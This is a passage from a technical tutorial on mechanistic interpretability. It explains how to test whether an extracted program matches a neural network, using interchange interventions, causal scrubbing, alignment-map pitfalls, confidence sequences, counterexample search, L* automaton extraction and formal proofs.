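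Astra had a Python environment and up to 50 rounds of running the model for this edit, so it could have found the change partly by trial and error. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) raises this possibility and notes that the prompt for the game experiment labelled what each input channel represented. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier human-led experiments of this kind.

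### Checking whether a model reads or remembers

Ahmed tested the reading part of the claim on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. He trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the network. He then asked Claude what images the network had learned to classify.

One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, a very well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. A model could guess this name from the size of the input and the number of outputs without reading any weights. Ahmed therefore added several checks. He changed the order of the outputs, scrambled the weights within each layer, and used less familiar datasets:

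| Network | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | CIFAR-10, in the standard order | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights scrambled | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits | 80% |
| Fast-food photographs | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

The reordered network is the most informative. The model found the group of vehicle outputs in its new position, which it could only have done by reading the numbers. But it still assigned the class names in their usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In the satellite network, which was 99.57% accurate, it found a feature for dark green that favoured the output for trees, but it labelled that output "frog".

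In the sessions, the model also reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. This led to some false conclusions. For a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the model looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence was strongest in the top row of the image, where heads and ears would be. Across all 78 units, it was strongest in the second row. Even a correct conclusion could have weak support. The model correctly concluded that the Japanese characters were grey, although the prompt described a colour image. But two of the networks trained on colour photographs also met its criterion for grey.

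Most of these results come from single runs. Ahmed never asked the model to compute a network's output for a specific input, which would have tested more directly whether it could follow the calculation, though tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The results show that a correct answer about a famous dataset is poor evidence that a model has understood the weights, but they do not refute the MIT report, because Ahmed did not test Astra.

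Training a model for the job gives better results, at least on tiny networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to compute a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. It had learned to use the block's input and ignore the block's weights. A classifier that does this could score 45.1%, because the block adds its result to its input.

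The language model then multiplied by one weight matrix at a time, and ordinary code combined the results and applied the nonlinear functions. Accuracy on unseen networks rose to 99%. This shows that a language model can read weights, but the method reproduces the network's calculation without shortening it. Learning to simulate networks also didn't help much with answering questions about them. A version that started from the simulator's learned weight-reading layers was worse at detecting hidden backdoors than one trained from scratch. It ranked a tampered network above a clean one with a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the other.

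### When a correct formula misleads

Familiar formulas can mislead people as well as language models. In the invented table of p and q, most programmers would recognise the absolute difference and stop there. That formula is right for 99.3% of entries, and its mistakes look like noise until someone lists them and sees that all but one involve a difference of 30 or more. The formula leaves out the network's ceiling.

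Two formulas can also give identical results but imply different causes. Digital-electronics textbooks often write the carry like this:

```
new_b = (c and d) or (b and (c != d))
```

This version treats creating a carry and passing one along as separate steps. It gives the same answers as `b + c + d > 1`, but it does not describe the hand-built adder. The term `c != d` is false when there is a carry and both digits are 0, and true when there is no carry and only one digit is 1. The shared sum s is 1 in both cases, and each of the three ReLU units has the same activation in both, so nothing in the hidden layer represents `c != d`. Researchers should present an intermediate term as a step in the network's computation only if they can find an activation that represents it.

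Rounding causes a different problem because it can correct the network's mistakes. For example, a network might count 1s with the rule h′ = 0.995h + x and round h to give its answer. It is always right on lists of ten bits, but it loses a little of its total at every step. After fifteen 1s in a row, h is 14.49, so it answers 14. The rounding step in MIPS, with its tolerance of 0.01, would turn 0.995 into 1 and produce a perfect counter. The program would then give different answers from the network on some longer lists, even though they agree on every list of ten bits.

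Rounding suits the aim of Michaud and colleagues, who judged programs by whether they performed the task, not by whether they matched the network. Their networks may have been less reliable than the programs. They report that every network reached 100% accuracy on at least one test batch, but a network that errs on average once in 65,536 inputs would still have a 37% chance of a perfect score on a batch of that size. If the contract is to reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, the researcher should also keep the unrounded program and compare both programs with the network on the held-back inputs. In this example, keeping 0.995 makes the program slightly longer but lets it predict the network's wrong answer at fifteen.

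## Testing whether the program and the network share the same causes

Two formulas for the carry gave identical results, but only one used quantities that the hand-built adder represents. Recorded values can't show which formula matches the network's computation. After decoding the program, the researcher therefore runs new interventions on the network and checks whether the program predicts their results.

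### Interchange accuracy

The main score is interchange accuracy. For a set D of input pairs, each with a base b and a source s,

interchange accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ [N(b, s) = P(b, s)]

N(b, s) is the network's answer on the base after the researcher copies in the source's activations for one variable. P(b, s) is the program's answer after the same variable takes its source value. The square bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. The procedure has five steps:

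1. Fix the program, the alignment map and the variable to test.
2. Draw pairs of inputs that played no part in fitting the map.
3. Run the program with the swap and write down its prediction for each pair.
4. Run the network with the corresponding swap.
5. Count the agreements, separately for pairs where the program predicts a changed answer and pairs where it predicts no change.

Without the split in the last step, the score can be misleadingly high. Suppose the task is to compare two pairs of shapes, with ten possible shapes, and the variable being tested is "the first pair is equal". This variable is true for a tenth of random inputs, so base and source differ on it in only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. An alignment map that points to activations with no effect would therefore score 82%.

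The pairs also have to separate rival programs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They compared seven programs, which differ in the quantity that a layer holds. Here are the predictions for an invented base of 2 + 3 + 4 and two possible sources:

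| Quantity copied from the source | Source 5 + 7 + 6 | Source 5 + 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 12 |
| Y | 13 | 9 |
| Z | 11 | 9 |
| X + Y | 16 | 12 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 9 |
| X + Z | 14 | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 12 |

The first source gives seven different predictions, so a single swap can rule out at least six of the programs. The second changes only X, and four programs predict the same answer. Running the programs takes almost no compute, so a researcher can search for pairs on which they disagree and run the network only on those. The researcher then needs to report the result on these selected pairs separately, since it is not an average over the contract's inputs.

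In the real network, Pîslar and colleagues could swap each number separately in the first four layers. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. The program whose single variable is the total scored 100% at every layer, because copying everything that determines the answer always produces the answer for the input it was copied from. That program's perfect score is therefore not evidence of how the network adds.

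### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test changes a variable and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, does roughly the opposite by keeping the program's variables the same and randomising everything the program treats as irrelevant.

For the shape-pairs task, suppose the program has two variables, `first` and `second`, which record whether each pair is equal. The steps are:

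1. Pick a reference input, such as triangle, triangle, square, pentagon. Here `first` is true and `second` is false.
2. For the activations that stand for `first`, draw another input at random from those where `first` is also true, and copy the activations from that run.
3. Do the same for `second`, with a separate input on which it is false.
4. For activations that the program does not use, copy values from a completely random input.
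5. Repeat this one level down. The program computes `first` from the first two shapes alone, so anything else that feeds those activations should also come from random inputs.
6. Run the remaining layers on this patchwork and record the loss, a measure of how bad the answer is. Average the loss over many reference inputs and draws.

The share of performance recovered is

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network)

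L_network is the ordinary loss, and L_shuffled is the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs. If L_network is 0.05, L_shuffled is 2.05, and the scrubbed loss is 0.25, the hypothesis recovers (2.05 − 0.25)/(2.05 − 0.05) = 1.80/2.00 = 90%.

A low score shows that the network uses a distinction the program ignores, such as treating two triangles differently from two squares. The test can't detect a program that has more detail than the network uses. If the program's variable were the exact pair of shapes, step 2 could only exchange one pair of triangles for another. If the variable were the whole input, scrubbing would replace nothing and recover 100%. The size limit in the behavioural contract has to exclude such programs.

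The formula also measures success at the task. If the contract requires the program to reproduce the network's mistakes too, the researcher should compare the scrubbed answers with the network's original answers on each input. Comparing each input separately also prevents gains on some inputs from offsetting losses on others.

### Putting the code inside the network

In a substitution test, the researcher removes a component and runs the code in its place. The code needs an adapter on each side, one to read the program's variables from the activations and one to write the results back in a form that the rest of the network can use. For the hand-built adder, the replacement for the whole update is:

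```
read:   (x, y) -> nearest of K, L, M, N -> a, b
code:   new_a = b ^ c ^ d
        new_b = (b + c + d > 1)
write:  (x, y) = K + new_a*(1.1, 0.4) + new_b*(-0.5, 1.3)
```

The network's own output function then computes the digit from x and y. In this example, the hybrid behaves exactly like the original. In a trained network, the `write` line would also remove the scatter of states within each cluster. If the outputs stayed the same over long strings, that would be good evidence that they don't depend on the scatter.

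The result should be compared with ablation. Suppose a language model gets 98% of answers right, 95% when a head is ablated, and 97% when code replaces the head. The code has recovered only two of the three percentage points lost to ablation, so the 97% alone overstates how well it replaces the head. Deliberately wrong code is another useful control. With `new_b` fixed at 0, the adder should stop carrying and answer 3 plus 1 with the digits 0, 1, 0, 0, which is 2. If a hybrid still gets the sum right with that code, something else is computing the carry, perhaps the adapters.

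Substitution can't show how the component computes its output. Both formulas for the carry would pass this test, since they return the same values. To choose between them, the researcher needs to run interchange interventions on the ReLU units that the code replaced.

### Maps that can fit anything

All of these tests depend on the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how much damage this can do. They proved that for any network and any program that solve the same task, some alignment map gives perfect interchange accuracy, provided that nothing limits the map's complexity. The proof makes five assumptions:

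- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The layers have room for the program's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each.
- The network solves the task.

For example, the program `larger`, which uses a flag to select one of the two inputs, failed on the three-unit network from the start. The map matched the flag to u1 and u2 together. Copying those units from a run on 9 and 4 into a run on 3 and 5 gave 6.5, but `larger` predicts 3.

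A flexible map can still make `larger` pass the test. For positive whole numbers, the three activations determine both inputs, so the map can re-encode each hidden state as a flag plus the input pair. Swapping only the flag then gives the combination "true, 3 and 5". No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused hidden state. One such state is (1, 1, 4), because u1 and u2 are never both positive in an ordinary run. The network's output is then (1 + 1 + 4)/2 = 3, exactly as `larger` predicts. The network itself still never selects an input, and its output matches only because the map was built to use a hidden state that produces the right answer.

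The hand-built adder violates the assumption about hidden states, because every history of inputs ends in one of only four states. No map can recover the age of a carry from state M, so the rival program that tracks this age still fails. The test rules out such programs less reliably in a trained network whose states vary slightly within each cluster, since a flexible map could use those differences.

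The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and it might have been impossible to find one from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks as flexible maps and compared them with linear maps of the kind that distributed alignment search uses.

On a version of the shape-pairs task with vectors instead of shapes, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer with flexible maps but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps would naturally conclude that the equality variables had become harder to find in that layer. Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, while a swap with no effect would score about 50%.

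In language models tested on the names task (Mary and John), the program's one variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of four Pythia models, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, learned the task. The result was starker here, because flexible maps gave perfect interchange accuracy on untrained versions of all four. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, even before the model had learned anything about the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end of training.

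Those maps were trained on the same names used in testing, although not the same sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, they could no longer align the program with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The main text says that the map "fails to generalise" to new names, but the appendix shows this failure only for the untrained model. So the experiment exposes a weakness in a common way of testing and suggests that using separate names for fitting and testing could fix it.

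### Many explanations for one small network

Even without flexible maps, several programs may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to list every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for explanations in two ways.

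A search that started from circuits found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The units in each circuit could be consistently labelled as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving 45,543 labellings in total. A second search started from two programs that build XOR from simpler gates, and looked for activations that could stand for the programs' intermediate values. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, leaving out any contained in a larger one, with at least one for each program.

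An invented network shows where some of this freedom comes from:

```
u = a + b
v = a + b
output = ReLU(u) - 2*ReLU(v - 1)
```

The output is the XOR of the two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A researcher could call u an OR gate, true above 0.5, and v an AND gate, true above 1.5, and then describe XOR as "OR but not AND". The description fits all four input pairs equally well if the two labels are exchanged.

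A swap can distinguish the two labellings. If the base input is 1 and 0 and we copy in u from a run on 1 and 1, then u is 2, v is 1, and the output is 2, which counts as true. If u is labelled as the OR gate, the swap changes nothing in the program, which also returns true. If u is labelled as the AND gate, the program returns false, so that labelling fails. The OR labelling passes every possible swap in this network.

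The 45,543 labellings only had to fit ordinary runs, so interchange interventions might have ruled out many of them. The 159 alignments had already passed that test and are harder to dismiss. But Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two places as two explanations, and someone who only wants to know which program the network runs would count fewer. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they sometimes added, so a wrong program has few chances to fail.

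As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from programs. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer units for each gate.

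Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That seems fair, but anyone who expects it to persist should do the same, since nobody has counted the explanations for a behaviour in a large model.

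### Making the tests harder to pass

The most common defence is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the lookup trick in the three-unit network, and in the Pythia experiments the linear score roughly followed the model's real ability. But Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Linear maps will also miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and admit they can't formally justify their own inclination towards them.

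Fixing the map before the test guards against an overly flexible map without assuming a particular form of storage. In the binary adder, the map came from the positions of the clusters and the length of the resulting code, so the swaps tested it independently. Distributed alignment search uses swaps to fit the map, so the researcher has to test it on swaps held back from training, at minimum new pairs of the same kind. It is probably better to hold back whole categories, such as names, templates or lengths, because in the experiment with separate names, the flexible map on the untrained model passed on new sentences but failed on new names. A researcher could also fit the map by swapping one variable at a time and test it by swapping two variables from different sources.

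Another safeguard is to fit the same kind of map, with the same data and effort, to a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores 80%, a score of 90% on the trained network is weak evidence. This control would have exposed the perfect scores on the untrained Pythia models. It isn't sufficient on its own, because a trained network contains more structure that a map could exploit. The control is worth running even when the map is simple, since the linear map scored above the model's own accuracy.

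These precautions reduce the number of programs that pass, but more than one may remain. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether that matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a network could accept any program that does so reliably. Treating all the programs that pass as equally good would be too lenient for the causal claim, because programs that agree on every intervention tested so far may disagree on the next.

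Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent, differing only in wording, if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their equivalence score compares altered versions of two networks. They applied it to the names task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in the Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2 Small and Medium. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results fit the earlier findings but depend on them, because Sun and Toneva made the altered versions by changing parts outside the known circuits. Their similarity measure is also linear, so it relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

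### Programs that hold for some inputs

Sometimes no candidate passes. Between layers 4 and 11 of the network that adds three numbers, every program except the trivial one succeeded only partially. A score of 70% could mean that the program is right for most inputs or misleading for all of them.

Pîslar and colleagues deal with this by assigning different programs to different inputs. They first test every pair of inputs under every program. For each program, they then collect the inputs with the best results, one at a time, for as long as the average interchange accuracy within the group stays above a chosen threshold. The program with the largest group keeps it, and the procedure repeats with the remaining inputs. Any input left at the end goes to the trivial program, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. The strength of the combined program is

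strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial program) / (all inputs)

Demanding higher accuracy usually reduces the strength. In a second experiment, GPT-2 Small learned to evaluate 64 short logical expressions. With an accuracy threshold of 100%, the single programs in one comparison covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. With a threshold of 80%, the single programs covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing.

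The result is more informative than one average, but it isn't yet a short program. The procedure lists the inputs for each branch, and under the behavioural contract every entry counts towards the program's size. A researcher still has to find a rule, such as "if X is at most 3", that reproduces the list and predicts the right branch for new inputs. The threshold also covers only swaps between inputs in the same group, so it doesn't establish what happens when the base and source belong to different branches.

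### Error bars when results guide the tests

Interchange accuracy is usually estimated from a sample, and the standard method for calculating its error bar assumes that the researcher fixed the sample in advance. In practice, most researchers check the score as it comes in, stop when it looks convincing, and try more interventions of the kind that just failed.

Stopping early is a problem because every check is another chance to be misled. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the researcher checks once. With five evenly spaced checks, at least one interval misses about 14% of the time, and with ten checks, about 19% of the time.

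Searching for failures biases the measured error rate. Suppose a program mispredicts 20% of swaps that involve a long carry chain and predicts all other swaps correctly. Long-chain swaps make up 5% of the contract's distribution, so the true error rate is 1%. If the researcher notices the pattern and draws half of all tests from long-chain swaps and half from the contract's distribution, long-chain swaps make up 52.5% of the tests and the observed error rate is 10.5%. Even a narrow error bar around 10.5% would describe this mix of tests, not the contract's distribution.

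Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides corrections for both problems. The researcher first declares the distributions of inputs and interventions that the claim covers. Later interventions may depend on earlier results, as long as a fixed share of them still comes from the declared distribution and each result gets the weight

weight = (declared probability of the intervention) / (probability with which the researcher actually drew it)

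In the example, a long-chain test has a weight of 5/52.5, or about 0.095, and any other test has a weight of 95/47.5 = 2. The weighted error rate is 10.5% × 0.095 = 1%, as it should be. Drawing half of the tests from the declared distribution also guarantees that no weight exceeds 2, so a single result can't dominate the estimate. The base inputs must still be drawn at random from their declared distribution.

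To allow repeated checks, Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every test. With a probability of at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any point. In the simplest version, this guarantee makes the intervals wider. After 1,000 unweighted tests, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.3 for an ordinary interval of the same type.

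A second version is usually much narrower. It works as if, for each possible value of the accuracy, a gambler started with one coin and bet on every result at odds that would be fair if that value were true. With fair odds, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler has reached 20. In Asiaee's experiments, this version typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple one.

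One experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true agreement rate was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap was raised to 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The choice of interventions affected the score far more than sampling error did, so a score means very little unless the distribution of interventions is stated.

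In the same example, directing tests towards likely failures roughly doubled the number needed for this kind of confirmation, from 64 to 131. Asiaee found it more useful for discovering failures than for confirming a high score. In simulations of the guarantee, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting. Asiaee describes this as at or above the promised level, but that level is 95% in the other experiments, so the 93% result deserves a closer look.

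If a researcher tests 20 programs and reports the best, each interval should allow only a twentieth of the total error probability, to correct for the number of programs compared. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed program and a fixed map, so a researcher who changes either after a failure has to start the count again.

Asiaee says explicitly that the method can't show whether a score measures the right thing. With enough tests, the method would give a very narrow interval just below 100% for one of the flexible maps on an untrained Pythia model.

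## Searching for counterexamples and proving there are none

A program can score highly on sampled tests and still disagree with the network on some inputs. Finding one such input is often more useful than finding another thousand where they agree, because it reveals an error the researcher can fix.

### The repair loop

Once there is a first draft of the program, the work becomes a loop:

```
repeat:
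    search for an input or intervention on which program and network disagree
    if the search finds none within its budget: stop
    rerun the case to rule out a recording error
    shrink it to the shortest case that still disagrees
    find the first step at which the two differ
    repair the earliest stage at fault and redo the stages after it
    keep the case for retesting, and draw fresh tests for the score
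```

Shrinking means deleting one item at a time for as long as the disagreement remains. It leaves fewer steps to compare.

To find the first differing step, the researcher computes the coordinates from the network's activations and compares them with the program's variables. If they match at every step but the answers differ, the output formula is wrong. If they first differ at step 7, for example, the researcher feeds the recorded coordinates from step 6 into the fitted operator. If the operator gives the network's values for step 7, the code implements the operator incorrectly. If it doesn't, either the operator or the coordinates are at fault. Two recorded steps with the same coordinates and input but different coordinates at the next step would show that the coordinates are at fault, because they lack closure.

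| Where the disagreement appears | Stage most likely at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only on inputs that the contract leaves out | Contract | Extend the contract, or state the limit |
| Where the network makes a mistake and the program doesn't | Contract or code | Check that the reference is the network, and undo any rounding |
| Between the network and its own recording | Recording | Record again from the same copy of the network |
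| Between two runs with equal coordinates and inputs | Coordinates | Find the distinction they miss |
| In long runs, although single steps look right | Operator | Refit on runs as long as the contract requires |
| In a few isolated table entries | Formula | Rerun those entries, then correct the table or the formula |
| In swaps, although ordinary answers agree | Alignment map, or the whole program | Try a simpler map fixed in advance, then a rival program |
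| In swaps that should change the answer but don't | Circuit | Look for a second part that holds the same variable |

These are only the likeliest causes. A long run can also go wrong because the coordinates omit a variable that changes slowly.

Narrowing the contract is the easiest and most tempting repair. It is legitimate if the researcher says openly that the claim is now smaller. But if the researcher narrows the contract after every failure, it will end up covering only the inputs on which the program already worked.

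### Ways to search

Random tests are the simplest search, and the only one that gives a failure rate. If the program and the network disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit used earlier for rare table entries:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A single failure among n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

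The same reasoning works for distances, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, show. The largest of 59 independently sampled distances has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. Independence is easy to lose, however. They combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones to make a million pairs, but many pairs share an input, so for this calculation they count them as only 1,000 samples. The rule also assumes that the researcher drew the tests from the contract's own distribution and fixed the program beforehand. (Tests chosen in response to earlier results need the weights described in the previous section.)

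Enumerating small cases covers every input up to some length, including those that random tests would almost never draw. There are only 8,190 strings of one to 12 round brackets, but a 38-symbol alphabet gives 3 billion strings of length six.

If the network and the program are both finite-state machines, checking every input up to a certain length can prove that they agree on inputs of any length. Two machines with m and n states that differ at all must differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols (a standard result in automata theory). The hand-built adder visits only four states, and the ripple-carry program also has four, so the bound is six symbols. Agreement on all 4⁶ = 4,096 pairs of six-digit strings therefore proves that they agree on strings of any length.

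Most networks come with no such guarantee, so the researcher also needs to test inputs longer than those used for fitting. Longer inputs expose slow drift, counters that reach a ceiling, and memory that fades. The network that counted 1s with the rule h′ = 0.995h + x matched a perfect counter on every list of ten bits. On lists of 15 bits, it disagreed with the counter on 6 of the 32,768 possibilities, and a test of 1,000 random lists would miss all six 83% of the time.

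A guided search finds a counterexample in 15 trials. It starts from any list and flips one bit at a time, keeping each flip that widens the gap between h and the true count. Every 1 except one in the last position widens the gap, so the search soon reaches fourteen 1s followed by a 0 or a 1, and both of those lists are counterexamples. The gap grows long before the rounded answer changes, so it can guide the search when checking only whether the answer is right would not.

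An evolutionary search does this with a population of inputs. For images and other continuous inputs, the gradient of the gap shows which way to change each value. Both searches can produce inputs that the contract excludes, so each candidate needs checking. Both can also get stuck, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists.

If two rival programs survive all this, the best input to try next is one on which they disagree, like the sum that exposed the adder with an eight-column window. When both programs are finite-state machines, a computer can find the shortest such input without running the network. It runs the two machines side by side on the same strings, starting with the shortest, and stops at the first pair of states with different outputs.

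### Extracting an automaton by queries

Weiss and colleagues based their extraction method on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for constructing an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one string and records whether the network accepts it. An equivalence query compares a complete automaton with the network and, if they differ, returns a string that only one of them accepts.

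Suppose a network accepts bit strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. L* keeps a table of beginnings and endings, and each entry records the network's verdict on the two joined together:

| Beginning | No ending | Ending 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

At first the table has only the "no ending" column. The beginnings 1 and 11 have identical rows, so L* treats them as one state and proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. An equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the network accepts. L* uses it to find that the ending 1 separates 1 from 11, and adds a column for that ending. There are now three different rows, and the row for 111 repeats the first, so the next automaton has three states and is correct.

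Each membership query takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate them by comparing the automaton with a division of the hidden states into regions, as described earlier. All hidden states start in one region. The algorithm follows the automaton and the regions in parallel and looks for two strings that reach the same region but different automaton states. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits, so some ending must lead from those two states to different answers. The algorithm adds that ending to both strings and runs the network on them to determine whether to correct the automaton or split the region.

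Most splits add one region. The first is more drastic and cuts along the ten or so hidden units that differ most, because otherwise the procedure might accept a tiny, wrong automaton. Every counterexample is genuine because the procedure checks it against the network. But finding none doesn't prove the automaton correct, since the automaton and the regions can agree with each other while both misdescribe the network, as Weiss and colleagues point out.

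They tested the method on two networks that checked whether brackets were balanced in strings that also contained letters. Both networks had classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample extended the automaton by one level of nesting, and within 400 seconds the automata for both networks reached depth 8. With random strings in place of the region method, they reached depths of only 2 and 3. The method also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted.

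When each repair adds one more state for one more level of nesting, the researcher should suspect that the network counts depth, and replace the growing list of states with an integer variable. An automaton with finitely many states can't handle unlimited nesting depth. The unbalanced string suggests, however, that the network's own count isn't reliable at every depth.

Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, yet within seconds the method found that the network accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @. A 400-second random search found no counterexample beyond an example supplied at the start. By the 3/n rule, the error-free test result limits the error rate to about 0.15% on strings like those in the test set, but it gives no limit for strings that the test generator rarely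 or never produces.

Weiss and colleagues never obtained a usable automaton for the email network. After 178 seconds, the proposed automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* does not tolerate noise, so the automaton has to reproduce every quirk of the network. A researcher who wanted a short program would have to accept some errors or narrow the contract.

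### Worst cases for published circuits

The same approach works on circuits in language models. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. Two were in GPT-2 Small, for the names task and for completing dates. The third was in a four-layer model that names the next parameter in the description of a Python function. They measured the KL divergence between the output of the full model and that of the circuit, with everything outside the circuit taking its values from a corrupted input:

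| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Dates | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model is certain of its answer and the divergence uses natural logarithms, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 0.6%, and 14.64 means a probability of less than one in a million.

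The names circuit often did worst on sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, which may mean that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst cases for Python parameters used the same function as the corrupted input, and the circuit tended to copy that function's parameter `file`. The dates circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

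The test was harder than the ones the circuits had originally passed. Earlier datasets paired each sentence with a corrupted version that differed only in the names, whereas here the corrupted sentence could also mention another place and object. This change may explain part of the high mean divergence. The divergence still counts against a claim that nothing outside the circuits matters, but the change is relevant to a contract that specifies how to pair the inputs.

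These results are old, and the models were small even at the time. Later work has moved towards guarantees. The confidence sequences in the previous section bound the failure rate during an open-ended search, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) tries to prove that a whole region of inputs contains no counterexample.

### Proving the program and proving the network

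If the contract covers a finite set of inputs, the most direct proof is to run the program and the network on every input and check that their answers match. This proves agreement only for the exact copy of the network and the arithmetic used. It is easy to check all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary strings this way. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set, and it doesn't show that the network reaches its answers the way the program does.

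Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify that their extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including pairs outside the test set. The published program loops over exactly ten columns, so this covers only pairs of ten-digit strings. They wrote the proof by hand and hope to automate this step.

The reasoning behind such a proof is short. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the columns read so far, S the number written so far, and i the number of columns. At every stage,

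S + 2ⁱ × carry = A + B

The equation holds at the start, when everything is zero. In the next column, the program replaces the total b + c + d with an output digit and a new carry, and in all four cases the digit plus twice the carry equals that total. The equation therefore still holds after that column and every later one.

The Dafny proof is only about the program, so it would be just as valid if the network had learned something else. To apply it to the network, one must also prove that the network's state always follows the program's.

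For the hand-built adder, that proof is also short. Let q be the fraction in the first line of its code, which is 0 without a carry and 1 with one. Substituting the formulas for x and y cancels almost everything and leaves

new q = ReLU(q + c + d − 1) − ReLU(q + c + d − 2)

When q is between 0 and 1, the new q is 0 if both digits are 0, unchanged if only one digit is 1, and 1 if both are 1. Since q starts at 0, it can only be 0 or 1, and it is exactly the program's carry. A similar substitution gives the right output digit. In exact arithmetic, the network therefore adds correctly at every length. The rule also never enlarges an error in q. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding adds an error of about 10⁻⁷ per step, so it would take millions of consecutive columns with a single 1 to corrupt the carry.

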